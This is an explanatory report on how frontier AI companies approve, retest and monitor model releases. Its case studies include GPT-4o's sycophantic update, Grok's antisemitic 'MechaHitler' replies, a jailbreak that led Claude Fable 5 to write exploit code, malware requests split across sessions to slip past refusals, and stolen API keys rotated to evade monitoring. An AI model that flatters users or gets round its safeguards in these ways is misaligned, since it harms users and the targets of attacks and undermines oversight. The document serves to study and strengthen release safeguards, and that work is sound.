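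A developer may also argue that its model adds little risk because competitors' models are already as dangerous. Anthropic calls this marginal risk. If it relies on this argument, the company promises to still acknowledge any significant absolute risks its models pose. It must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how much the comparison influenced its decision, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These requirements make the argument easier to challenge, but the total risk can still grow if every company reasons this way.

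### Who can say no

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend against a release, but it has no veto, because the company's leadership decides.

OpenAI's nonprofit parent may have more power. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) says that state attorneys general secured commitments from OpenAI about how it makes safety decisions, and that the nonprofit kept full control over these decisions when the company restructured. The group was writing about the testing that led to the Hugging Face incident, but if it is right, the nonprofit also has final responsibility for safety decisions about a release.

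At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of it afterwards. The officer also approves individual deployment decisions, which matters because a model can come out between Risk Reports. The board and trust need to approve the decision only when marginal risk plays a major role. Requiring more approvals makes sense in that case, because the company is relying on its competitors' risks to justify its own.

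Some of Anthropic's other rules make it harder to hide a bad decision. At least 200 employees receive the complete Risk Report, and staff can report violations of the policy anonymously. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. The reviewer does not judge whether the decisions were right. None of these people can block a release.

### Releases that companies delayed or narrowed

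The public record includes at least two clear cases from 2026 in which a company held back a release because of its safeguards. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections, and then restricted the advanced cyber functions.

On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei explained that the company's misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause had already delayed some launches, and Anthropic intends to continue it until the classifiers improve.

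This pause on releases depends on the filters and has no fixed length. The six-week delay applies to the start of pretraining, though Johnson's article treats the two as one decision. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also describes a pause on "general release", which may leave room for giving a model to a few selected users.

Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, limiting staff use while it continued testing and improved its monitoring and controls. Weak misuse filters would be a poor reason to restrict trusted employees, so the delay seems to have addressed the danger from the model's own actions.

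The release pause is good evidence that a failed safeguard test can stop a launch even when the company has strong commercial reasons to go ahead. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic had made its stock market debut only 11 days earlier, after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. However, Anthropic itself set the standard, tested its filters against it and will decide when they are good enough.

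In both cases, the companies postponed or limited a release rather than cancelling it. Cancellations are harder to count because a company may never disclose a model it abandoned before announcing it, or may keep training an unsafe snapshot until it can release a better version, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

### What outsiders can check before release

Outsiders can test models, question the company's reasoning and sometimes publish their disagreement, but none of the arrangements described here lets them stop a release.

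Government institutes test models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company as one of the first to sign such agreements with the American and British institutes. The British institute later tested Astra. Because the agreements are voluntary, the institutes' access, time and right to publish depend on what the company accepts.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei called in June for mandatory tests of the risks from cyberattacks, biology, loss of control and automated research. In November he proposed that government agencies, or organisations they license, carry out mandatory tests. He also suggested that new legislation could let a federal centre decide when a pause is warranted.

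Contracted evaluators bring specialist skills to a particular test. OpenAI says their results help inform its deployment decisions and protect it from merely confirming its own views. According to the marketing company Stan Ventures, OpenAI lets evaluators use early snapshots, sometimes see the model's written reasoning, and publish their work without the confidential details. Their time can be very short, as when Apollo Research had three days with Astra.

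Short tests on a nearly finished model also come too late to catch dangers from the company's internal use of it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that the risk depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an evaluator who receives only the model can't inspect. Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

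#### METR at Anthropic

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to such a programme in September. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. The evaluators' role is to verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how they are trained.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work with "employee-like access". Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It says evaluators need to be independent, which includes owning no equity in the company they evaluate.

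EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their conclusions but can require METR to remove some sensitive information.

Those removals can be extensive. In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but removed most of what METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose this and to describe the missing evidence in general terms. Readers therefore know how much is missing but have to trust METR's judgment of it.

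METR used the same access to review Anthropic's August Risk Report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but said the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. It is useful for the public to see this disagreement, but the review came out nearly four months after 15 July, too late to affect any decision made that summer.

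Anthropic's outside review also normally comes late in the process. After the chief executive approves the Risk Report, the company gives it to the board and trust, and sends it to outside reviewers within a week of doing so. The reviewers then have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it wants to move towards completing the outside review before the board and trust conduct theirs.

#### Four assessors at OpenAI

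OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise of "employee-like access" in September. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in November. OpenAI gives each of them access for a particular project.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an investigation of whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) gives the terms for METR and Goodfire.

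| Assessor | Access | Time | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected models and snapshots, training data, monitoring systems and approved employees | Six people for four months | Two reports; OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce | A few models with their full written reasoning, selected alignment tests and safety documents | Six weeks from early December | A report on released models only; OpenAI may request removal of non-public information |
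| METR, according to Mowshowitz | Snapshots and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a further test of its monitors is planned | No stated length | No specific terms stated |
| Goodfire, according to Mowshowitz | The inner workings of models, for monitoring and correcting training | No stated length | Some findings, though the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether they can see more material. Transluce takes no payment and can publish a list of the requests OpenAI turned down. It can also take a dispute to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee is outside the company's management and will receive the full report, including the parts about unreleased models, which the public will not see.

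Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

Critics think these limits make the programme much weaker than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She argued that employees help outsiders notice what they have missed. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

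The criticism is justified, since an assessor with a narrow project may never learn of a more serious problem elsewhere. But even this access covers training records and internal tests that an evaluator given three days with a nearly finished model would not see. Mowshowitz similarly welcomes the programme and the choice of partners but says it does not fulfil the promise.

Findings may also be published too late to influence a release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before the findings are published. This delay is reasonable for a jailbreak that others could copy, but if OpenAI releases the model during that time, customers will be using it before they can read the findings.

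## Retesting when a released model changes

When a company approves a release, it approves one set of weights with specific instructions, tools and filters. Customers rarely use that exact combination for long. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year of its launch. Before each change, someone has to decide whether the earlier test results still apply.

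### What can change after approval

After Larch's developer approves it for release, each change in the table could alter the risk. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic's frameworks cover some of these changes much more clearly than others.

| Change to Larch | How it could raise the risk | Grounds for a new assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | More training improves Larch's hacking or makes it more deceptive | Yes at all three companies, if capability rises enough |
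| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) | A new line makes Larch abusive or easier to mislead | No framework names it. OpenAI's rule on significant changes could cover a major rewrite |
| Tools and memory | Larch can carry out an attack it could previously only describe, or continue one from an earlier conversation | OpenAI: yes, for significant new features that outdate its earlier reports. Google and Anthropic: only if they count the result as a more capable model |
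| Context length (how much text the model can take in at once) and reasoning budget | Larch can work on longer and harder tasks | No framework names them, though a large increase could count as a significant feature at OpenAI |
| Filters | More harmful answers reach users | OpenAI: yes, if its Safeguards Report no longer applies. Anthropic: it must report noteworthy changes, usually afterwards. Google: a weaker filter alone does not trigger a new capability assessment |
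| Price | An attacker can afford more attempts | No framework names it |

Changing a model's filters can matter as much as changing its weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) notes that Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Claude Fable 5 but narrower filters, is available only by invitation. If Anthropic removed Fable's additional filters, the public would in effect get Mythos.

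### How big a change has to be

OpenAI applies its framework to any update that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks an existing Safeguards Report does not address. A minor update to a model that already has approved High safeguards may therefore need no new review unless it could reach the Critical threshold. The framework also covers incremental updates and distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one, if their capability rises unexpectedly. However, a company may not notice an unexpected increase unless it tests for one. When it is unclear whether the framework covers an update, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

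Google's rule for retesting later versions depends partly on whether they are materially more capable. Google judges this by the model's origin, its size, the kinds of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. It compares the new version with the last snapshot that had a full assessment, which may be several releases old. Staff make this comparison at the end of a post-training run, so adding a tool or changing a prompt without further training would not automatically trigger a comparison.

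Both companies reduce this problem by giving the model generous resources in the original tests. OpenAI runs its capability tests at the highest available settings, and Google tries to give the model the tools and computing time that later products are likely to have. If Larch's testers gave it a debugger and a day to work, the results still apply when its developer later adds a debugger to the product. But they don't cover a tool that nobody had thought of at the time.

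Anthropic used to have an explicit rule for accumulated improvements. Under version 2.2 of its policy, a model needed a comprehensive assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last model that received one. This meant either an improvement on automated tests equivalent to at least four times as much effective compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and better elicitation. Anthropic used calendar time for the second condition because it had no good way to measure how much these smaller improvements added.

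The current policy relies on periodic Risk Reports and extra analyses instead. Anthropic also promises either to keep its safeguards as the last report described them or to track and report noteworthy changes. It says it should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. These commitments are useful because they cover filters and access rules as well as weights, but the public may learn of a change months after it takes effect.

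The EU Code of Practice requires a developer to repeat its risk assessment before updating its Model Report, according to *EU's General Purpose AI Code*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Any change, even a new price, could in principle trigger a reassessment if it undermines the reasons for accepting the risk, but this depends on the developer recognising that the change matters.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

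On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reinforcement learning reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

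OpenAI also tested the combined model before release:

| Test | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of questions | Maths, coding, chat quality, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly help for malicious users, and answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not block the release |
| Expert testers | How the model felt to use | Some disliked the change in tone and style, and some thought its behaviour felt slightly off |
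| A/B tests, in which a small group of users tried the new version | Ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of these tests measured sycophancy directly. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but had not yet made that work part of the release process. The expert testers did not explicitly report sycophancy either. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good test results against a few people's vague unease. It released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

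The user ratings were weaker evidence than they seemed because thumbs-up data had helped both train the update and judge it. A model that has learned to please users will probably get good ratings from them, even if it pleases them through flattery. The expert testers were a more independent check, but they had no agreed way to turn their impression into a reason to stop the launch.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and by Sunday saw that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

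The company then promised to treat hallucination (stating false things as fact), deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch. It had previously used its hallucination and deception tests more to track overall progress. It also committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even when A/B tests look good. It was adding sycophancy tests and planned an extra trial phase for volunteers in some cases. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, so it promised to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

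These changes address the main fault, which was that nobody had decided beforehand what a bad result in the experts' testing would mean. They still leave room for judgement, because OpenAI did not say how many testers have to object or how strongly.

### The Grok incident of July 2025

OpenAI's quick repair showed that a system prompt alone can substantially change how a model behaves. Two months later, a change in instructions caused xAI's chatbot Grok, which answers posts on the social network X, to produce antisemitic replies, praise Hitler and call itself "MechaHitler" (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, 2025).

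The Dutch web page *Groks instructies* reproduces xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code that prepared input for the Grok account on X and accidentally added a set of old instructions to that input. They included instructions not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct" and to understand and reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. If a post was hateful, Grok now tended to reply in the same tone.

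xAI noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July and switched the account off at about 3:13 p.m., some 16 hours after the update. To find the cause, staff removed instructions and ran experiments until they had identified three responsible lines. They deleted the old instructions, rebuilt the system and replayed the posts that had provoked the worst answers. Other products that used the same models were not affected, which supports xAI's claim that the fault was outside the weights.

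Old code may not have been the only cause. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions, telling it to "not shy away" from politically incorrect claims. xAI's experiments suggest that the accidentally added lines were the cause, but the deliberate change, which also required no new weights, may have made their effect worse.

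The update fell under xAI's ordinary testing of changes to the Grok account, which xAI says follows standard procedures and happens before release. But the detailed procedure it describes starts with a new version of the underlying model. Staff first test that model alone, then connect it to the Grok account and test the whole system, including its prompt and tools, against the range of people who post on X. The second test might well have caught the problem, since it covers the part of the system that failed. xAI does not say whether anyone ran it on the code update.

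xAI had a warning in May 2025, when someone made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt and the bot began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI admitting that the change had bypassed its review of prompts. The company promised additional checks and began publishing its prompts, according to VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. But a review of edits to the prompt can miss text that a program adds later, as happened in July.

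After the July incident, xAI said it had introduced additional pre-release processes but did not describe them. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (December 2025) calls for reviews before deployment and for sharing benchmark results with relevant audiences after major releases, but it still sets no rule for retesting after a change to a prompt, a tool or the surrounding code.

xAI's framework focuses on catastrophic misuse and loss of control, so it mostly doesn't cover hateful posts, just as OpenAI's didn't cover sycophancy. But xAI also lists system prompts among its safeguards against requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, so a faulty code update could weaken a protection the framework relies on.

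### Small changes that add up

Repeating every test after every change would be impractical. A full assessment may include expert red teaming, outside evaluators and studies in real laboratories. If it took four weeks and Larch's developer had an update ready every two weeks, the developer would have to release half as many updates or run two assessments at once. Waiting can also be dangerous when the update fixes a fault. OpenAI would have left a sycophantic model running for longer if it had needed a full assessment before changing the prompt. Returning to a version that has already passed its tests is a good candidate for an exemption from full retesting.

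Another reason for quick tests, according to OpenAI, is that better reasoning methods let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major training run. It uses automated tests to keep up, and slower expert studies to check that the automated tests measure the right things.

A developer can state in advance which later models an assessment will cover. Anthropic's *Pilot Risk Report* (2025) focused on Claude Opus 4 but listed conditions under which its analysis would apply to a later model, and Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.1 met them. Setting conditions in advance saves work, and it avoids leaving the decision about whether an earlier assessment still applies entirely to people who want to release the next version.

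Exempting small updates from full assessment is risky because they can add up to a large change. Suppose Larch scored 60 on a cyber test at its last full assessment and would be dangerous at 80. If the developer releases an update every month and each adds 3 points, Larch will score 81 after seven months. A quick test measures the score after each update, but only a full assessment leads to a review of Larch's safeguards, so Larch could pass 80 without that review.

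| When the developer runs a full assessment | Number in seven months | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Before every update | 7 | The last one finds the score of 81 before release |
| After a gain of at least 5 points over the previous version | 0 | Larch passes 80 without a full assessment |
| After a gain of at least 5 points since the last full assessment | 3 | They find scores of 66, 72 and 78 |
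| Every six months | 1 | It finds a score of 78 |

Comparing Larch with the last fully assessed version is much better than comparing it with the previous month's version, but it isn't enough alone. The seventh update adds only 3 points to the 78 Larch scored at its last full assessment, so it is exempt from another one even though it takes Larch past 80. The developer should therefore also strengthen the safeguards when Larch reaches a warning level of 75. If Larch scores below 75 at a full assessment, an exempt gain of less than 5 points can't take it to 80.

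The six-month rule works here only because progress is slow. If each update added 4 points, Larch would reach 80 in the fifth month, before the assessment was due.

Google compares new versions with the last fully assessed one and sets alert thresholds below its critical levels, which is close to the combination that works. OpenAI's framework doesn't specify which earlier version to compare against when judging whether an incremental update has become unexpectedly capable.

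Different kinds of changes can also add up, and a capability score will not show all of them. In the next example, four teams each make one small change to Larch or its product.

| What an attacker faces | At approval | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting past the refusals | 10% | 15% |
| Chance that the filter misses a harmful answer | 5% | 7.5% |
| Chance that the answer gives a working attack | 20% | 30% |
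| Attempts the attacker can afford | 100 | 150 |

If the attempts and the safeguards are independent, each attempt has a 0.1% chance of producing a working attack when the model is approved (10% × 5% × 20%). Over 100 attempts, the attacker has about a 10% chance of at least one success. Any one of the four changes raises that to about 14%, which a reviewer might reasonably accept. All four together raise it to about 40%. The fourth change, cutting the price by a third, needs no engineering and lets the attacker make 150 attempts for the same money.

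To catch this, the developer has to test the current product as a whole and compare it with the product it originally approved. Someone also has to record every change since then, including changes to prices and filters, which different departments may handle. Even a test of the whole product can miss problems if it measures the wrong things. OpenAI tested the combined GPT-4o update but had no test for sycophancy.

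## Monitoring after release

Each earlier checkpoint begins with a decision inside the company, such as starting a training run or shipping an update. After release, customers and attackers can also change the risk, even if the company changes nothing. Monitoring has to show whether the live product is still as safe as the people who approved it believed, and catch harm early enough to limit it.

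### What only real use can reveal

Larch's testers try it alone or with tools they have chosen. Customers connect it to other software, other models and human workers in ways the testers never thought of. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based app studio that did all three. In the studio's network of more than 20 dating apps, Claude played over 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 real people in two weeks. Hired workers handled the video calls and sent messages that another company's model had suggested. Anthropic found that nobody could have recognised the deception from a single exchange, because each one looked like ordinary role-play.

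Some failures are too rare for tests to find. If Larch does something dangerous in one conversation in a million, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of catching it. In a product with 100 million conversations a day, it will happen about 100 times a day.

Attackers also keep inventing new methods and copying each other's. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. A year later, Anthropic had seen the same approach from every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals.

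Misuse spread over many conversations is hard to detect because no single conversation looks serious. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake news for livestreams. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the developer split the work into small pieces across later sessions.

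Monitoring has to cover older models too. One researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this subject, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which had weaker safeguards. Anthropic thinks these models gave only limited help, mainly because they can't do expert-level biology.

### From signal to action

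An investigation starts with a signal, such as a flag from a classifier, an unusual pattern of accounts or a jailbreak that an outside researcher reports. Signals can also come from competitors. For example, Anthropic found a covert political campaign in Kenya after OpenAI warned it about people who had returned to OpenAI's platform.

Staff then have to find out whether the signal is real and how far the problem extends. They try to reproduce a reported jailbreak. For suspected misuse, they read the surrounding conversations and look for other accounts with the same infrastructure or usage patterns.

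The mildest response is to block one answer. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that a classifier can pause an answer while a larger model reads the whole conversation and decides whether to block the answer. Flags can also lead to an account review, and the company can ban clearly malicious users.

Banning a user who exploits a jailbreak leaves it available to everyone else, so the company has to patch the safeguard, usually by retraining a classifier. If a patch would take too long, the company can limit access to users it trusts or withdraw the model.

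Some of these responses have to be automatic. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* mentions an attack that went from one stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. An investigator who opens the case the next morning can still trace the attacker's other accounts, but can't prevent the break-in.

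### Why most flags are false

Suppose that one in a million of Larch's conversations is harmful. Its developer has a detector that catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. On a day with 100 million conversations, the results are:

| | Harmful conversations | Harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 99,999,900 |
| Flagged | 99 | About 100,000 |
| Not flagged | 1 | About 99,900,000 |

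The chance that a flagged conversation is harmful is 99 ÷ (99 + 100,000), or about one in a thousand. As with Larch's filter before release, harmless use is so common that it causes most of the flags.

If a person needs five minutes to check each flag, checking them all would take about 8,300 hours a day. The developer would need more than 1,000 full-time reviewers to find 99 harmful conversations. The reviewers would see about a thousand false alarms for every real case, so they might start dismissing flags out of habit.

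Cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would mean that about one flag in a hundred is real, while catching the one missed conversation would barely help.

Another solution is to have a larger model check the flags first, as OpenAI does with some of Sol's answers. If that model keeps 95% of real cases and dismisses 99% of false alarms, people receive about 94 real cases and 1,000 false ones. About one in twelve of these flags is real, and a dozen reviewers can handle them. As with refusals and filters, this calculation is optimistic if both models make the same mistakes.

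Counting flags across a whole account also helps separate attackers from harmless users. Suppose the 100 million daily conversations come from 10 million accounts, each with 300 conversations a month. If the remaining false alarms fall at random, only about 45 harmless accounts will get two or more in a month. An attacker who has 20 harmful conversations on one account will almost certainly get at least two flags. In practice, false alarms don't fall at random, because someone like a security teacher may trigger them every week. An attacker can also avoid repeat flags by spreading the 20 conversations over 20 accounts.

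Human reviewers should therefore spend most of their time on cases backed by several signals. The developer can pause an answer after a single flag, because a short delay does little harm to an innocent customer. But it should not ban anyone based on a single flag from the first detector, because doing so would ban about a thousand innocent people for each guilty one.

Concentrating on groups with more misuse also makes sense. If one in a thousand conversations from accounts that use a suspicious proxy service is harmful, about half of the same detector's flags on those accounts are correct.

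### Two misuse cases from 2026

Anthropic's September report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose notable cases rather than typical ones and could include only misuse it had detected, so the report can't show how often monitoring fails.

In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. The attacker searched public software packages for exposed API keys, the codes that give a customer's software access to Claude. A tool then switched between the stolen keys, so the attacks blended in with the owners' normal traffic.

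The campaign ran on these keys for a month. Anthropic doesn't give the time from first misuse to detection. The attacker had already got inside at least 14 of 42 targets and copied an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of data, including records of political donors, a mailbox of 15,000 messages and applications from students, some of them minors. The attacker also built a search engine on the dark web for looking up people connected with the targeted political movement.

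Anthropic says it strengthened its safeguards after each operation in the report, but it names no specific change for this one. It advises customers to protect AI keys as carefully as their other important passwords, which is sensible because the attacker took the keys from customers rather than from Anthropic.

In the second case, from May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would alter the chikungunya virus in ways that could help it spread and evade immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to work at a military institute, so Anthropic investigated further.

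Investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform relayed its traffic through American servers and used a zero-data-retention service, which doesn't store conversations. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relays, and informed other AI companies and the authorities.

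The operator returned within days. The platform's developer then built a system that sent biology questions to other companies' more permissive models, and Claude wrote much of the code. The virus research also continued, with Claude helping edit the results. Anthropic doesn't say how long the platform had existed before the blocked request. It also doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm, so the known damage is that Anthropic lost control over who used its model.

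Anthropic says it is using the findings to improve its detection. From this case and four others in biology, it concluded that a classifier alone can't separate beneficial from harmful research. It now thinks companies should offer the most advanced biological abilities only to users they have vetted, and keep enough data to notice misuse.

In some other cases, a ban came too late to stop the finished product. A consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system covering roughly 25 million SIM cards for Mali's intelligence service. The system runs on local computers with local models, so it still works without Claude.

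### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Companies rarely withdraw a model completely, but Anthropic did so three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It had released Claude Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to selected partners on the same day as Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its own staff, the American and British governments and private groups spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. None found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

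Amazon researchers then found a narrower way around the safeguards while testing the released model. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, in which it is a major investor. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, and he did so that day. Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies contacted officials.

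The next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received an export control order that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable and Mythos. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic describes the technique as essentially asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Fable identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed far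 out of proportion to it.

A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for dismissing the bypass as isolated instead of fixing it or pausing access. Another official said no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos.

Anthropic has the better evidence about what Amazon's researchers obtained, which was little more than other models already offered. But officials also had to consider what the next bypass might reveal, and a gap in the filters matters more when the model behind them is unusually dangerous. The two sides had not agreed beforehand how serious a bypass must be to justify withdrawing the model. Anthropic argued that the government's standard would stop nearly all new releases, since every company's safeguards have narrow gaps.

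Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored global access to Fable the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Mythos had already returned for some American organisations.

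Anthropic is now drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has four criteria:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people can find it

Amazon's technique would probably score low on the first two but might score higher on the third, because it needed only a simple request. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start adding protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports 24 hours a day.

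### Where monitoring is weak or absent

Monitoring works best when the developer runs the model, knows the customer and keeps the conversations. Many customers don't want their data stored, but a company that deletes it immediately can't easily connect today's request with last week's, though it can still filter each answer. Anthropic made 30 days of data retention a condition of using Fable, even though this harmed its relations with customers. Stored data also lets investigators examine past activity. In one search of 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, Anthropic found roughly 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

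Customers can also use Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Depending on its agreement with Anthropic, the cloud company may know more than Anthropic about who the customer is, and a response may require both companies to act. When Anthropic restored Fable on its own services on 1 July, it still had to re-enable access on the three clouds. Resellers can also make users harder to identify. One relay served more than a dozen unrelated customers through a single Claude account, so Anthropic could easily have mistaken them for one user.

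If Larch's developer publishes the weights, it can't monitor the copies people download. It can't see what people ask them, ban anyone from using them or make users install a safer version. It learns about misuse only if someone else discovers and reports it, though it can still warn the public and improve later models.

A developer can switch off a hosted model but not a downloaded one, so a developer that publishes weights needs much stronger evidence before release. On the night Anthropic withdrew Fable, Willison (2026) was sending the model a short message about once a minute. It answered normally just before 9:58 p.m. Eastern time, and a minute later he got an error.

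Distillation can cause a similar problem even if the developer keeps the weights private. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to a campaign by Alibaba to train its own models on Claude's answers. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another. Claude's safeguards do not carry over to a model trained this way, and Anthropic cannot monitor that model's users.

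### What a gradual release buys

A gradual release lets a company observe some real use before exposing everyone to the risk. Suppose again that Larch fails dangerously in one conversation in a million. Its developer first gives Larch to 1,000 people who each have 100 conversations a day for two weeks.

| Stage | Conversations | Chance of at least one failure | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
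| Tests before release | 10,000 | 1% | 0.01 |
| Two-week limited release | 1.4 million | 75% | 1.4 |
| First day of general release | 100 million | Almost certain | 100 |

The limited release will probably produce the failure once or twice, while a general release would produce it about 100 times on the first day. These early failures are useful only if the developer detects them through monitoring and is willing to delay the general release.

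A small group of known users also makes it easier to narrow access. In April 2026, Anthropic gave an earlier Mythos model to 12 companies and later to about 40 more, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had similar tools. When the American government later asked Anthropic to remove one telecommunications company's access, Anthropic did so quickly, a source told Herrera and Nolan. Hundreds of millions of people could use Fable, and Anthropic had no comparable way to exclude only the users the government was worried about.

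Selected users can reveal accidents and false alarms, but they are a poor sample of attackers, so the developer still needs red teams to look for deliberate misuse.

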